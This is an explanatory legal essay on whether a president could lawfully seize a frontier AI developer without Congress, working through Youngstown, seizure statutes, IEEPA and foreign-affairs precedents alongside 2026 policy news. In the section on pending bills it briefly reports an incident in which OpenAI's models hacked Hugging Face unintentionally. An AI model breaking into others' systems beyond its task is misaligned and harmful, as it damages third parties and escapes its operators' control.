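# How the Current Supreme Court Would Likely Treat a Presidential Seizure of an AI Company Without Congress

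## What did the 1952 steel seizure case decide, and what would the same dispute over an AI company look like?

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), known as the steel seizure case, is the leading Supreme Court decision on what a president may do without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorized the seizure. Truman relied on inherent power, meaning authority that a president claims directly from the Constitution. The Court ruled against him by six votes to three.

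No president has tried to seize an artificial intelligence company without Congress. A president who believed the country was in a race with China might want direct control of a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, without waiting for Congress to act. The justices in 1952 agreed on less than their vote suggests, and whether the current Court would stop such a seizure depends first on what they did agree on.

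### The steel order

The steel companies and their union had disagreed over a new contract since late 1951. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that handled labor disputes in defense industries. The union accepted the board's recommendations, the companies rejected them, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. A few hours earlier, on 8 April, Truman signed Executive Order 10340. Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, took possession of the mills and told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States, under his direction.

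The takeover was limited. The shareholders still owned the mills and could collect dividends, and Sawyer was to return control once he judged that national defense no longer required the government to operate them. The government still seized the companies in the sense that it took operating control, which does not require a change of owner.

Truman reported to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, saying that Congress could reject what he had done. Congress did nothing. The companies went to court and won an injunction, and the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June, less than eight weeks after the order.

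### Six votes, several reasons

Justice Hugo Black's short, nearly absolute opinion for the Supreme Court said that the President's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." No act of Congress authorized the seizure. Two statutes let presidents take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and its lawyers had called the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, too cumbersome for the crisis.

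Because no statute authorized the seizure, Truman's authority had to come from the Constitution, and Black found none there. He held that the President's command of the armed forces does not include the power to take private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production. Truman also could not rely on the Vesting Clause, the opening words of Article II, which give "the executive Power" to the President. Truman had set a policy for an industry and told an official to write rules for it, which Black considered lawmaking, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. The government argued that earlier presidents had seized businesses without a statute. Black answered that even if they had, Congress had not lost its powers as a result.

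Justice William Douglas joined him and added that only Congress can authorize a taking or make one lawful after the fact, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes and only Congress can raise the money. That reasoning would apply unchanged to an AI company.

Justice Felix Frankfurter also joined Black's opinion, but he thought the separation of powers was more complicated than it suggested. In his view, long practice could show what powers a president has if presidents had followed it systematically and Congress had known of it and never objected. Lawyers now call this historical gloss. Frankfurter's example was *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), in which the Court upheld a president's withdrawal of public land from private claims. Presidents had made such withdrawals 252 times over 80 years.

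Frankfurter then counted earlier seizures of industry. Woodrow Wilson made eleven, all under statutes or what he took to be statutory authority. Franklin Roosevelt made twelve before Congress passed a general wartime seizure law in June 1943. Existing law covered three of those, and six more followed the declaration of war in December 1941. The other three came in the second half of 1941, and Frankfurter did not think three seizures made a tradition. Congress had granted seizure powers at least sixteen times since 1916, always with limits. In 1947, while writing the Taft-Hartley Act on labor disputes, it considered giving the President a standing power to seize plants hit by strikes and decided against it. The House rejected one such amendment by more than three to one.

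Justice Robert Jackson had an awkward history with the subject. As Roosevelt's Attorney General he had publicly defended one of those 1941 seizures, of an aircraft plant in California, and the government now cited it against the steel companies. He replied that a judge cannot treat an advocate's statements as authority, even when the advocate was himself. His concurrence sorts presidential acts into three categories:

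1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The President then has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate, and his authority is at its maximum.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President has only his own powers to draw on, in a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may both have authority. Jackson expected events to decide such cases more than legal theory would.
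3. The act conflicts with what Congress has said or implied. The President's power is then "at its lowest ebb". He has his own constitutional powers minus any that Congress has over the subject, and a court can side with him only by ruling that Congress may not act on the matter at all.

Jackson put the steel order in the third category. Congress had provided several ways for the government to acquire plants or keep them running, and Truman had used none of them, which left little to support the order. Jackson refused to read the Vesting Clause as a grant of every conceivable executive power. The government also argued that Truman, having sent troops to Korea on his own authority, could seize the steel those troops needed. Jackson could think of no doctrine "more sinister and alarming" than one that let a president enlarge his control at home by committing forces abroad. On emergency powers,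 he pointed to Weimar Germany, where the constitution let the president suspend basic rights and governments used the power more than 250 times in 13 years.

The last two votes came on narrower grounds. Justice Harold Burton voted against Truman because Congress had prescribed procedures for such strikes and had kept the question of seizure for itself. He expressly did not decide what a president could do about an imminent invasion or a threatened attack. Justice Tom Clark would not join Black's opinion. He believed that the Constitution gives the President "extensive authority in times of grave and imperative national emergency". He voted against Truman only because Congress had provided methods for handling the emergency and Truman had not followed them. One of those methods, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, let the President take over a plant that failed to fill a defense order.

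Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He listed presidents from Washington onward who had acted first and turned to Congress afterward. He also noted that 84 percent of the output of certain alloy steels was going into military goods. Vinson thought Truman was preserving programs that Congress had enacted, just long enough for Congress to decide what to do, and he accused the majority of holding a "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency.

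### Why judges reach for Jackson's opinion

Black's opinion had five votes, so formally it is the law. But Frankfurter, Jackson and Burton each wrote separately, and each gave great weight to what Congress had done about seizures. Under Black's reasoning, that hardly matters, because a president loses if he has neither a statute nor an express constitutional grant. Only Black and Douglas seem to have accepted that rule without reservation. The other seven justices, including Clark and the three dissenters, left at least some room for a president to act without a statute. Jackson probably left the least, since he was openly unimpressed by the case for emergency powers without legislation.

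Black's rule also fits badly with things that presidents had done for generations and courts had accepted, such as the land withdrawals in *Midwest Oil*. Jackson's categories are easier to work with. They require a judge to find out what Congress has said about the subject, which judges know how to do, and either side can win under them. The Court used them to uphold a president's settlement with Iran in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) and to rule against a president in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A teaching edition of the Supreme Court's *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952) introduces the case through Jackson's categories, as the test that courts often cite.

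The choice between Black's and Jackson's opinions could decide an AI company's case. Under Black's rule, the company wins if the government concedes that no statute authorizes the seizure. If Jackson's categories govern, the outcome depends heavily on whether Congress has refused the president this power or merely kept silent. Silence would put the case in what Jackson called the "zone of twilight," where a president with an alarming account of Chinese progress has a serious argument for the seizure.

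### The same dispute over an AI company

Suppose a president orders a cabinet secretary to seize a frontier AI developer's data centers and model weights, and to direct its staff. (Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.) The president's stated reason is a race with China. Congress has not declared war. The president relies on no statute, and the order has no provision ending the seizure if Congress does not approve it. The company sues the same day.

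The President's legal claim would be very close to Truman's, and weaker on several points. Truman lost even though American forces had taken more than 108,000 casualties in Korea by the time of the ruling. He also faced the shutdown of an entire basic industry, which the dissenters relied on heavily. Vinson wrote that nobody was asking the Supreme Court to consider the seizure of "even a single industrial plant". The AI developer in the hypothetical is a single company that is running normally, and the government just wants to run it itself, so the President might not have won even Vinson's vote. Vinson could also point to $130 billion that Congress had appropriated for defense and military aid since the start of the Korean War, all of it in some way dependent on steel. A president who seized an AI company would need to identify a similar congressional program that would fail without the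 seizure.

Other differences help the President. Much of what the 1952 majority said about the will of Congress concerned strikes, and this dispute involves no strike. Government lawyers would say that in 1947 Congress rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes, but that it has never considered seizure for an AI race. They would quote Burton's reservation about a threatened attack and Clark's words about grave emergencies, and argue that losing the lead in AI might be permanent.

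Frankfurter also left open whether a president could order a short, explicitly temporary seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. A careful White House lawyer would probably draft the order that way. The order in the hypothetical has no such clause, so the President has to defend an open-ended seizure, as Truman did.

Commerce Secretary Sawyer could give back the steel mills he seized in 1952, but a secretary who had held an AI company's model weights for a month could return the data centers and still have a copy of the weights.

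### Stakes, pressure and seizure in 2026

When TIME asked President Donald Trump in September 2026 whether he would nationalize the frontier AI labs, he said no, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). He had, however, told reporters on 5 June that the government might take equity in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said, as quoted in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He had already raised the idea with the companies' representatives, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump to meet with AI companies as White House explores public stake*.

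Some of the interest came from the industry. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds. Stan reported that Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. When TIME also asked Trump why the government did not take shares in the labs as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

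By November 2026, the government held stakes in 40 companies (Klaassen, 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*). It began with Intel in August 2025, when it acquired 433 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. Much of that money was unpaid grants the government had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip manufacturing.

Klaassen regards these stakes as bids for control, and they may be, but they differ legally from the steel order. Intel agreed to the sale and got something in return, whereas the steel companies never consented to the seizure. A shareholder with 9.9 percent can also vote its shares but cannot give the company's engineers orders. A company that signs a deal has little reason to sue over it, and without a lawsuit no court can apply *Youngstown*.

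Pressure blurs the line between agreement and seizure, because a company may sign when refusing looks worse. In October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others and answers to him and his chief of staff. It has no statutory authority or budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The Force needs neither to coordinate, but a president who told it to take possession of a company would again have to claim inherent power. However, one of its four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission and has opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. A company under investigation might make large concessions before it went to court.

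Trump's own words could undermine a later claim of emergency. In an interview that TIME (2026) published on 1 October, he said of AI, "We're winning against the world by a lot." If he seized a developer soon afterwards because of the AI race, its lawyers would quote that sentence prominently in their brief.

### The nine justices

Republican presidents appointed six of the nine sitting justices. George H. W. Bush appointed Clarence Thomas, and George W. Bush appointed Chief Justice John Roberts and Samuel Alito. Trump appointed Neil Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett in his first term. Barack Obama appointed Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, and Joe Biden appointed Ketanji Brown Jackson, who is not related to the Justice Jackson of 1952.

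For part of 2026 it looked as though that list might change. In June National Public Radio mistakenly published a prewritten story that Alito was retiring, then quickly retracted it. In August he confirmed that he was staying for another term (ABC News, *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court*, 2026). Democrats then won the Senate in November, which left Republicans only a few more weeks to confirm a successor. *Alito Will Not Retire From Supreme Court Immediately* (Political Wire, 2026) quoted a New York Times report that he still did not intend to leave immediately. *SCOTUS Justices Rebuff Desperate MAGA Pleas* (Fiallo, 2026) reported that Thomas, at 78 the older of the two, was also unmoved by calls to step down. Any vacancy after the new Senate sits in January 2027 would need Democratic votes to fill.

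Knowing which president appointed each justice is not enough to predict how the Court would rule. Roosevelt and Truman, both Democrats, had appointed every justice who heard the steel case. Truman had chosen four of them, and two of those four, Burton and Clark, voted against him.

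## Has Congress already refused the power to seize an AI company?

Justice Jackson wrote that the steel seizure did not fit his second category because Congress had not left the seizure of private property "an open field." The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, the Selective Service Act of 1948 and the Defense Production Act of 1950 already covered it. Today only the seizure provision of the 1948 act is both in force and relevant to an AI company, because Congress let the 1950 act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953 and the Taft-Hartley rules apply to labor disputes.

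If those laws and later ones amount to a refusal, the seizure of an AI company falls in Jackson's third category, and the President has to show that Congress had no right to refuse. That would be very hard to show for a commercial company on American soil. Justice Black, writing for the Supreme Court in 1952, called Congress's power to adopt policies like those in Truman's order "beyond question."

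### The missing vote

The steel companies could point to a vote in 1947, when Congress rejected an amendment to Taft-Hartley that would have authorized seizures. Black wrote that members apparently thought seizure, like compulsory arbitration, would interfere with collective bargaining. They chose mediation, boards of inquiry and temporary injunctions instead, and if all of that failed, the union could strike. That history shows what Congress thought about breaking strikes, but it is weak evidence of any congressional view on seizing model weights.

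An AI company probably can't cite a vote in which Congress refused the power to seize it. Members of Congress have written many AI bills, but none of the 11 that cleared committee over the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The company would have to argue that Congress refused the power in laws it did pass, most of which predate large AI models by decades.

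### Priority orders and the lost requisition power

A White House lawyer would probably start with the Defense Production Act. Title I lets the President require a company to accept government contracts for materials and services and put them ahead of its other work. He can do so when he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense," according to the Congressional Research Service report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The report also lists two findings he must make: that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The act's text requires those findings for controlling the general market, so an order to a single company may not need them.

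A priority order leaves the company's managers in charge. It could put the Pentagon ahead of other customers for a developer's models, but the government would have trouble using it to get the weights. Commerce Department rules let a firm reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, unless the department directs otherwise. The weights of a model that customers can use only through the developer's servers fit that description well.

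The act came up in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use of its models, as Grantham-Philips (2026) explained in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk, which hurts a company's business but does not give the government control of it.

The original act had seven titles, including Title II, which gave the President the power to requisition property. When the act came up for renewal in 1953, Congress kept Titles I, III and VII and let the other four expire, ending the requisition power and the powers over wages, prices and labor disputes. Congress has reauthorized the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. It could have restored the requisition power in any reauthorization after 1953, but the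 three titles now in force do not include it.

The company would rely heavily on this. But the Korean War also ended in 1953, and letting a wartime power expire is weaker evidence of refusal than voting down a proposal to create one. Most of the later renewals only changed the law's expiration date.

The act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 and again to 30 September. The latest extension, section 2004 of a stopgap funding bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026), replaced "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" and changed nothing else in the act. The stopgap passed the Senate 90-6 and the House 370-48 and became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Government funding also runs out on 11 December. In Trapnell (2026), *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown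 looms*, Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, which would probably include a further extension of the act.

If the Defense Production Act lapsed again, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts, as the law firm Haynes Boone advised during the 2025 gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, but none of them lets a president compel production. A president who seized a developer during a lapse could not rely on his most flexible statute. The lapse itself would add little to the company's argument that Congress had refused the power, because a missed deadline does not show that Congress decided to withhold it.

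### The seizure laws that remain

The 1948 provision is still in the U.S. Code, at 50 U.S.C. § 3816, *Utilization of industry*. Under it, the President can order articles or materials that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces. He must tell the company that the order falls under this section, and the company must fill it on his schedule. If the company refuses or fails, he may take "immediate possession" of its plant and operate it to produce what the government requires. The government pays rent. Anyone who willfully refuses to fill the order faces up to three years in prison.

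Since 1973, before placing an order worth more than $25 million, the President has had to notify the Armed Services Committees of both houses and then wait through 60 days of continuous session, during which either house can block the order. The Supreme Court struck down one-house vetoes of this kind in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so this one is probably invalid. The notice and waiting requirements might well survive, though, and the delay would be a problem for a president who says the country is about to lose the AI race.

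The president could try to provoke a refusal by ordering a military version of a model for under $25 million, on terms the company had publicly said it would never accept, and then seize the data centers when it declined. The company would argue that a model is not an "article." In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court read the same word in a trade statute to cover only physical things. The company would also argue that Congress had not authorized its commercial models exclusively for the armed forces. Even a valid seizure under § 3816 would be for filling military orders, so a cabinet secretary could not use it to take over the company's research.

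The section still has a paragraph just for steel. It lets the President require steel producers to set aside a share of their output for military orders and take the plants of any that refuse. Congress has not added a similar paragraph for chips or computing.

A second seizure law, 10 U.S.C. § 4882 (*Industrial mobilization*), is harder to use. It lets the President place compulsory orders and take a plant that refuses them, if the plant makes arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces" or could readily convert to making them. But he can do this only "in time of war or when war is imminent." A technology race doesn't meet that condition unless the President is prepared to say he expects a war with China soon. Congress enacted the section in its present form in 1993 and amended it the next year to let the head of any department, not just the Secretary of Defense, carry out a seizure.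 It kept the war condition both times. This history may help the company more than anything from the 1940s, because it shows a fairly recent Congress deciding when a president may take a factory.

### Foreign property and patents

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the usual legal basis for economic sanctions. Trump also used it to impose tariffs on most imports, until the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that it does not authorize tariffs. To invoke IEEPA, a president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad and declare a national emergency. Chinese progress in AI could meet the first requirement, and the president can meet the second by signing a declaration. He may then, among other things, "direct and compel" the use or transfer of property, which seems to help a government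 that wants to obtain model weights.

However, IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The government might point to a developer's foreign investors, such as the Japanese group SoftBank, which has put billions of dollars into OpenAI. Lower courts have read "any interest" broadly in sanctions cases. But the servers and the weights belong to the company, not its shareholders. If one foreign shareholder were enough, a president could use IEEPA to take over nearly any large company in America. In the tariff case, the Court described the statute's verbs as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce. Three of the six justices in the majority also wanted clear authorization from Congress for a power of that size, and "direct and compel" does not clearly authorize nationalization.

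IEEPA's history hurts the President's case more than its text does. Congress wrote it to replace most peacetime uses of the Trading with the Enemy Act, and deliberately left out the powers to take title to foreign property and to regulate purely domestic transactions. In 2001 Congress let the President confiscate property again, but only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part. It would be odd if Congress had denied the President ownership of a foreign company's assets in peacetime but left him free to take an American company's.

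Patent law gives a President only limited support for seizing an AI company. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the government can use a patented invention without the owner's permission, and the owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot get an order to stop the use. The section treats copyright in much the same way. Patents are public documents, however, and model weights are valuable largely because they are secret. Section 1498 would protect an agency that copied a developer's patented training method, but it gives no official the right to enter a data center and copy files.

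### What Congress was considering in 2026

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The lawmakers' summary doesn't mention a power to take over a company. Another bipartisan bill from that month would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone intending it.

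The shutdown bill is more interesting for a court because it would give the government drastic power over a developer without giving it the developer's models. If Congress enacted it in that form, the company could argue that Congress had considered AI emergencies and chosen to authorize a shutdown rather than a seizure. Until then, a judge should give the bill almost no weight.

The same goes for H.R. 7688, the bill to modernize the Defense Production Act, although it got further. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41-0 in April. The bill would confine priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, and limit the act's use to buy equity in companies. In August the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate. The emergency requirement would do little to restrain a determined president anyway, because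 he declares national emergencies himself.

### Reading the silence

The company's lawyers would present all of this as a pattern. Congress has considered seizure many times since 1916. It allows seizure when a firm refuses a military order or war is near, requires payment, and gave up the general requisition power more than 70 years ago. If a president could take a company without meeting those conditions, he would have no reason to meet them. The lawyers would conclude that the case belongs in Jackson's third category.

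Government lawyers would say that the pattern exists only in hindsight. Congress wrote these laws for munitions, steel and foreign bank accounts, and was not considering AI models when it voted in 1948 or 1977. They would quote *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court said that Congress cannot anticipate every action a president may need to take, and that its failure to authorize one does not necessarily mean disapproval, especially in foreign policy and national security. On that view, the case would fall in the second category.

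The lapse of Title II may even help the President with a judge who thinks as Justice Clark did. Clark would have let the President's power depend on the gravity of the emergency if Congress had provided no method for handling it. A president can more easily say he had no lawful alternative when Congress has left fewer statutory powers in place. The company's best reply is that § 3816 was available and the President never tried it.

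*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is probably the best guide to how the Court would choose, because Congress had also never voted on the exact question in that case. José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. The police never told him he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with the state, 6–3.

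Bush's lawyers argued that the treaties had implicitly authorized his order and that Congress had gone along with such actions in the past. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, agreed that Bush's foreign policy reasons were "plainly compelling" but rejected both arguments. The Senate had ratified the treaties on the understanding that courts could not enforce the international judgments until Congress passed a law allowing it. Bush's order went against that understanding by making such a judgment binding without Congress, so Roberts put it in the third category. Presidents had long settled financial claims with foreign governments, but none had ever ordered state courts to reopen criminal cases.

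So the Court can infer a refusal from the way Congress set up a power, even if Congress never voted against the President. The company would ask the Court to draw the same inference from the conditions in the seizure statutes. The government could fairly respond that a non-self-executing treaty by definition needs further legislation, while a law about seizing arms plants does not necessarily forbid every other seizure. But its other argument in *Medellín*, that Congress had accepted the practice, failed there and would also fail here, since no president has ever seized an AI company.

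The order in the hypothetical seems more likely to fall in the third category, because it takes over a whole company, has no end date and follows none of the procedures Congress wrote. A narrower order would be a closer case. If the government copied the weights, paid for them and left the company to run itself, laws about operating factories would be less obviously an obstacle.

### Statutes first, the Constitution second

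The order in the hypothetical relies on no statute, but the lawyers defending it would almost surely cite several. A president acting with Congress's approval is in Jackson's first category, where he nearly always wins, and even a weak statutory argument carries little risk. Truman's lawyers made no statutory argument and lost. In the tariff case, the government relied on IEEPA alone and conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. In a seizure case, it would more likely follow Bush's lawyers in *Medellín* and argue first that existing law authorized the order, and then that the President could have issued it anyway.

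A President would find it hard to add a statutory justification after ordering a seizure, because Section 3816 requires him to tell the company that his order falls under that section, and IEEPA requires a declared emergency. A White House that planned ahead would write its statutory claims into the order.

The justices would have their own reasons to welcome those claims. They generally prefer to decide a case on a statute when they can, because Congress can correct a mistaken reading by passing another statute. If they found that a statute authorized the seizure, they could uphold it without ruling on inherent power. If they found that no statute did, and the government had conceded the question of inherent power as it did over tariffs, the company would win and *Youngstown* would be unchanged.

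If the government kept its second argument, the Court would have to answer it before ruling for the company, but could do so briefly. The justices could say, as Burton and Clark did in 1952, that Congress had provided a procedure and the President had not followed it, without deciding what he could do if no procedure existed. The White House could then place a formal order under § 3816, wait for the company to refuse it, and try again to seize the company.

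## Could foreign affairs power or past practice let the President win against Congress?

A president whose seizure of an AI company falls in Jackson's third category can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress may not limit. No president had won a foreign affairs case that way until the US Supreme Court decided *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, a dispute over one line in a boy's passport, in Barack Obama's favor in 2015.

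Lawyers defending the seizure would cite that case early in their brief. They would probably also argue from history, since Presidents have taken over businesses before without asking Congress, and the Court often treats long practice as evidence of what the Constitution allows.

### The Jerusalem passport

In 2002 Congress passed section 214(d) of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act, which required the Secretary of State to record "Israel" as the birthplace of any citizen born in Jerusalem who asked for it. President George W. Bush signed the law but said that treating it as mandatory would interfere with his constitutional authority. No president had ever acknowledged any country's sovereignty over Jerusalem. Menachem Zivotofsky was born there in 2002 to American parents. When his mother asked for "Israel" on his passport, embassy clerks told her it would say only "Jerusalem," and the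 family sued.

The government admitted that its refusal to follow the statute put the President in Jackson's third category, so he needed a power that was both "exclusive" and "conclusive." Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, found that the President has such a power to formally recognize foreign states, which means officially accepting that a state exists, that a regime is its government, or that a territory belongs to it.

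Kennedy started with the Constitution's text, which says the President receives ambassadors. In the eighteenth century, receiving an ambassador meant recognizing the country that sent him. The President also negotiates treaties and nominates American ambassadors, while Congress cannot open diplomatic relations by itself. Kennedy found that these clauses gave the President the power to recognize countries, so he did not decide whether the Vesting Clause added anything.

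He then argued that other governments need a single answer about whether the United States recognizes them as legitimate, and that one person can give that answer more clearly than 535 legislators. He added that a president can negotiate in secret and act quickly.

History mostly supported the same conclusion. In 1793 George Washington received the envoy of revolutionary France without consulting Congress. In 1818 Henry Clay, the Speaker of the House, tried to push the President into recognizing Argentina by funding a diplomat's salary, but Congress defeated his bill. When Jimmy Carter recognized the People's Republic of China, Congress passed a law on dealings with Taiwan but accepted his decision on recognition.

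Kennedy's last step was the most contested. He reasoned that if Congress cannot recognize a country, it also cannot make the President contradict his own position in an official document, so Section 214(d) was unconstitutional. The ruling let the President keep a word out of a passport, which is a much narrower power than taking someone's property.

### The broader power the Court declined

The government had asked for much more, claiming that the President has exclusive authority over diplomatic relations and "the bulk of foreign-affairs powers." It quoted *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), in which the Court called the President the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. Executive branch lawyers have relied on that phrase for decades. Harold Koh of Yale Law School sums up their argument as "Curtiss-Wright so I'm right," according to the law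 professor Franklin Rosenblatt in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown 'Gloss' Idea* (2026).

Kennedy rejected that reading of *Curtiss-Wright*. In that case, Congress had passed a resolution allowing the President to ban certain arms sales to South America, and the only question was whether Congress could give him that much discretion. The President was acting with Congress's authorization, which put him in what Jackson would later call the first category. The phrase "sole organ" came from an 1800 House speech by John Marshall about who speaks to foreign nations on the country's behalf. Kennedy wrote that Congress makes the law in foreign as well as domestic matters, and he cited *Youngstown* and *Medellín* to show that presidents remain subject to Congress's ordinary checks.

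Some readers doubted that this refusal would hold. The Congressional Research Service's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) warned that the Court's reasoning could give the executive an advantage in later foreign affairs disputes. *Zivotofsky v. Kerry and the Balance of Power* similarly finds that the opinion as a whole suggests *Curtiss-Wright* still has influence. Their concern is reasonable, because almost any president can say that a problem calls for unity, secrecy and speed, and one worried about Chinese AI would say so. But Kennedy used those considerations to support a power he had already found in specific clauses, and the Constitution has no clause about taking over companies to win a technology race.

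### What the other justices wrote

Five of today's justices took part in *Zivotofsky*. Sotomayor and Kagan joined Kennedy's opinion, Thomas agreed with part of the result and wrote separately, and Roberts and Alito dissented.

Thomas's theory would help a president most. Article I gives Congress the legislative powers "herein granted," but the Vesting Clause gives the President "the executive Power" without those words. Thomas concluded that the President holds everything the founding generation understood as executive power, including residual foreign affairs powers, his term for those the Constitution does not assign to someone else. His evidence included Locke, Blackstone and Montesquieu, as well as Washington's conduct of diplomacy.

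Even so, an AI company's lawyers could draw a good deal from Thomas's opinion. Residual powers are those left over after the Constitution's specific grants, one of which gives Congress power over commerce. Thomas upheld section 214(d) for consular reports of birth abroad, which are citizenship papers, because they fall under Congress's power over naturalization. He left open what happens when a residual power directly conflicts with an express power of Congress.

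Thomas's historical sources also separate foreign affairs from domestic government. Locke wrote of dealings with people outside the commonwealth. A 1778 report on a proposed Massachusetts constitution, which he quoted, divided executive power into external and internal parts and described the internal part as protecting "the subject and his property." These sources are poor support for seizing a company in San Francisco. Thomas has read presidential power more broadly in wartime cases, but no other justice joined him here.

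Roberts, in a dissent that Alito joined, wrote that the Court had never before accepted a president's "direct defiance of an Act of Congress" in foreign affairs. He seriously doubted that the recognition power was exclusive, and he thought a birthplace on a passport had nothing to do with recognition. Citing his own opinion in *Medellín*, he argued that if a general power over foreign relations did not let Bush override a state court, it surely did not let a president override Congress, which has large foreign affairs powers of its own.

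Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the main dissent, which Roberts and Alito joined. Scalia argued that when the President and Congress share authority over a subject, a statute prevails over the President's policy. He predicted that reasoning from practical advantages would "systematically favor the unitary President over the plural Congress." He added that Thomas's theory would produce a presidency "more reminiscent of George III than George Washington."

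Kennedy, Roberts and Scalia disagreed about the passport, but all three cited *Little v. Barreme* (1804), a case about a seizure. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress had authorized the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The executive branch ordered captains to stop ships coming from French ports as well, and one captain obeyed. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he was first inclined to side with the executive, but the Court made the captain pay damages.

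*Little* helps the AI company because Congress had not expressly prohibited the seizures covered by the order. Congress had authorized one kind of seizure without mentioning the other, and the Court treated that as a limit, even during hostilities at sea. The company would argue that a similar limit applies under the statutes that let a president take plants when a firm refuses a military order or war is near. The government could answer that a limit is easier to infer from a law passed for the conflict in question than from a law passed in 1948.

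### From a passport to a data center

To rely on *Zivotofsky*, the government would have to describe control of a frontier AI developer as part of the President's conduct of foreign affairs, and then show that this power is exclusive. A power he shares with Congress is not enough in the third category.

The argument that the President has exclusive power to seize a company looks close to hopeless. Congress can't send or receive ambassadors on its own, but it can regulate companies and decide when the government may take them over. It has passed seizure laws since 1916. If the President's power were exclusive, the limits in those laws would be unconstitutional, including the requirement in § 3816 that the government pay rent for a plant it takes. Kennedy also said that Congress could impose an embargo on a country the President had just recognized. It would be strange if Congress could cut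 off trade with China but had no say over who runs an American software business.

The government would have stronger precedent for arguing that foreign affairs power can reach property inside the United States. When Franklin Roosevelt recognized the Soviet government in 1933, he took over its claims to assets it had seized from Russian owners, including assets in New York. Courts in New York refused to give the assets to the federal government. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937) and *United States v. Pink* (1942), the Supreme Court ruled that they had to honor Roosevelt's agreement with the Soviets, even though he had made it without a statute.

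But that deal was part of recognizing the Soviet government, and the claims came from Soviet nationalizations. Kennedy also noted that Roosevelt had not contradicted any act of Congress in those cases. *Dames & Moore* likewise arose from an agreement with a foreign government. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit their most advanced AI systems, a president might argue that he needed control of American developers to carry out the agreement. In a race there is no such agreement, so the hypothetical president can't make that argument.

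In 1952, Jackson was willing to give presidents very wide latitude when they commanded the armed forces against the outside world, but not the same latitude when they turned that power inward over a domestic economic dispute. Government lawyers would reply that China is part of the outside world and that an AI race is not a labor dispute. Both statements are true, but the President's order would still apply to an American company, its employees and its buildings.

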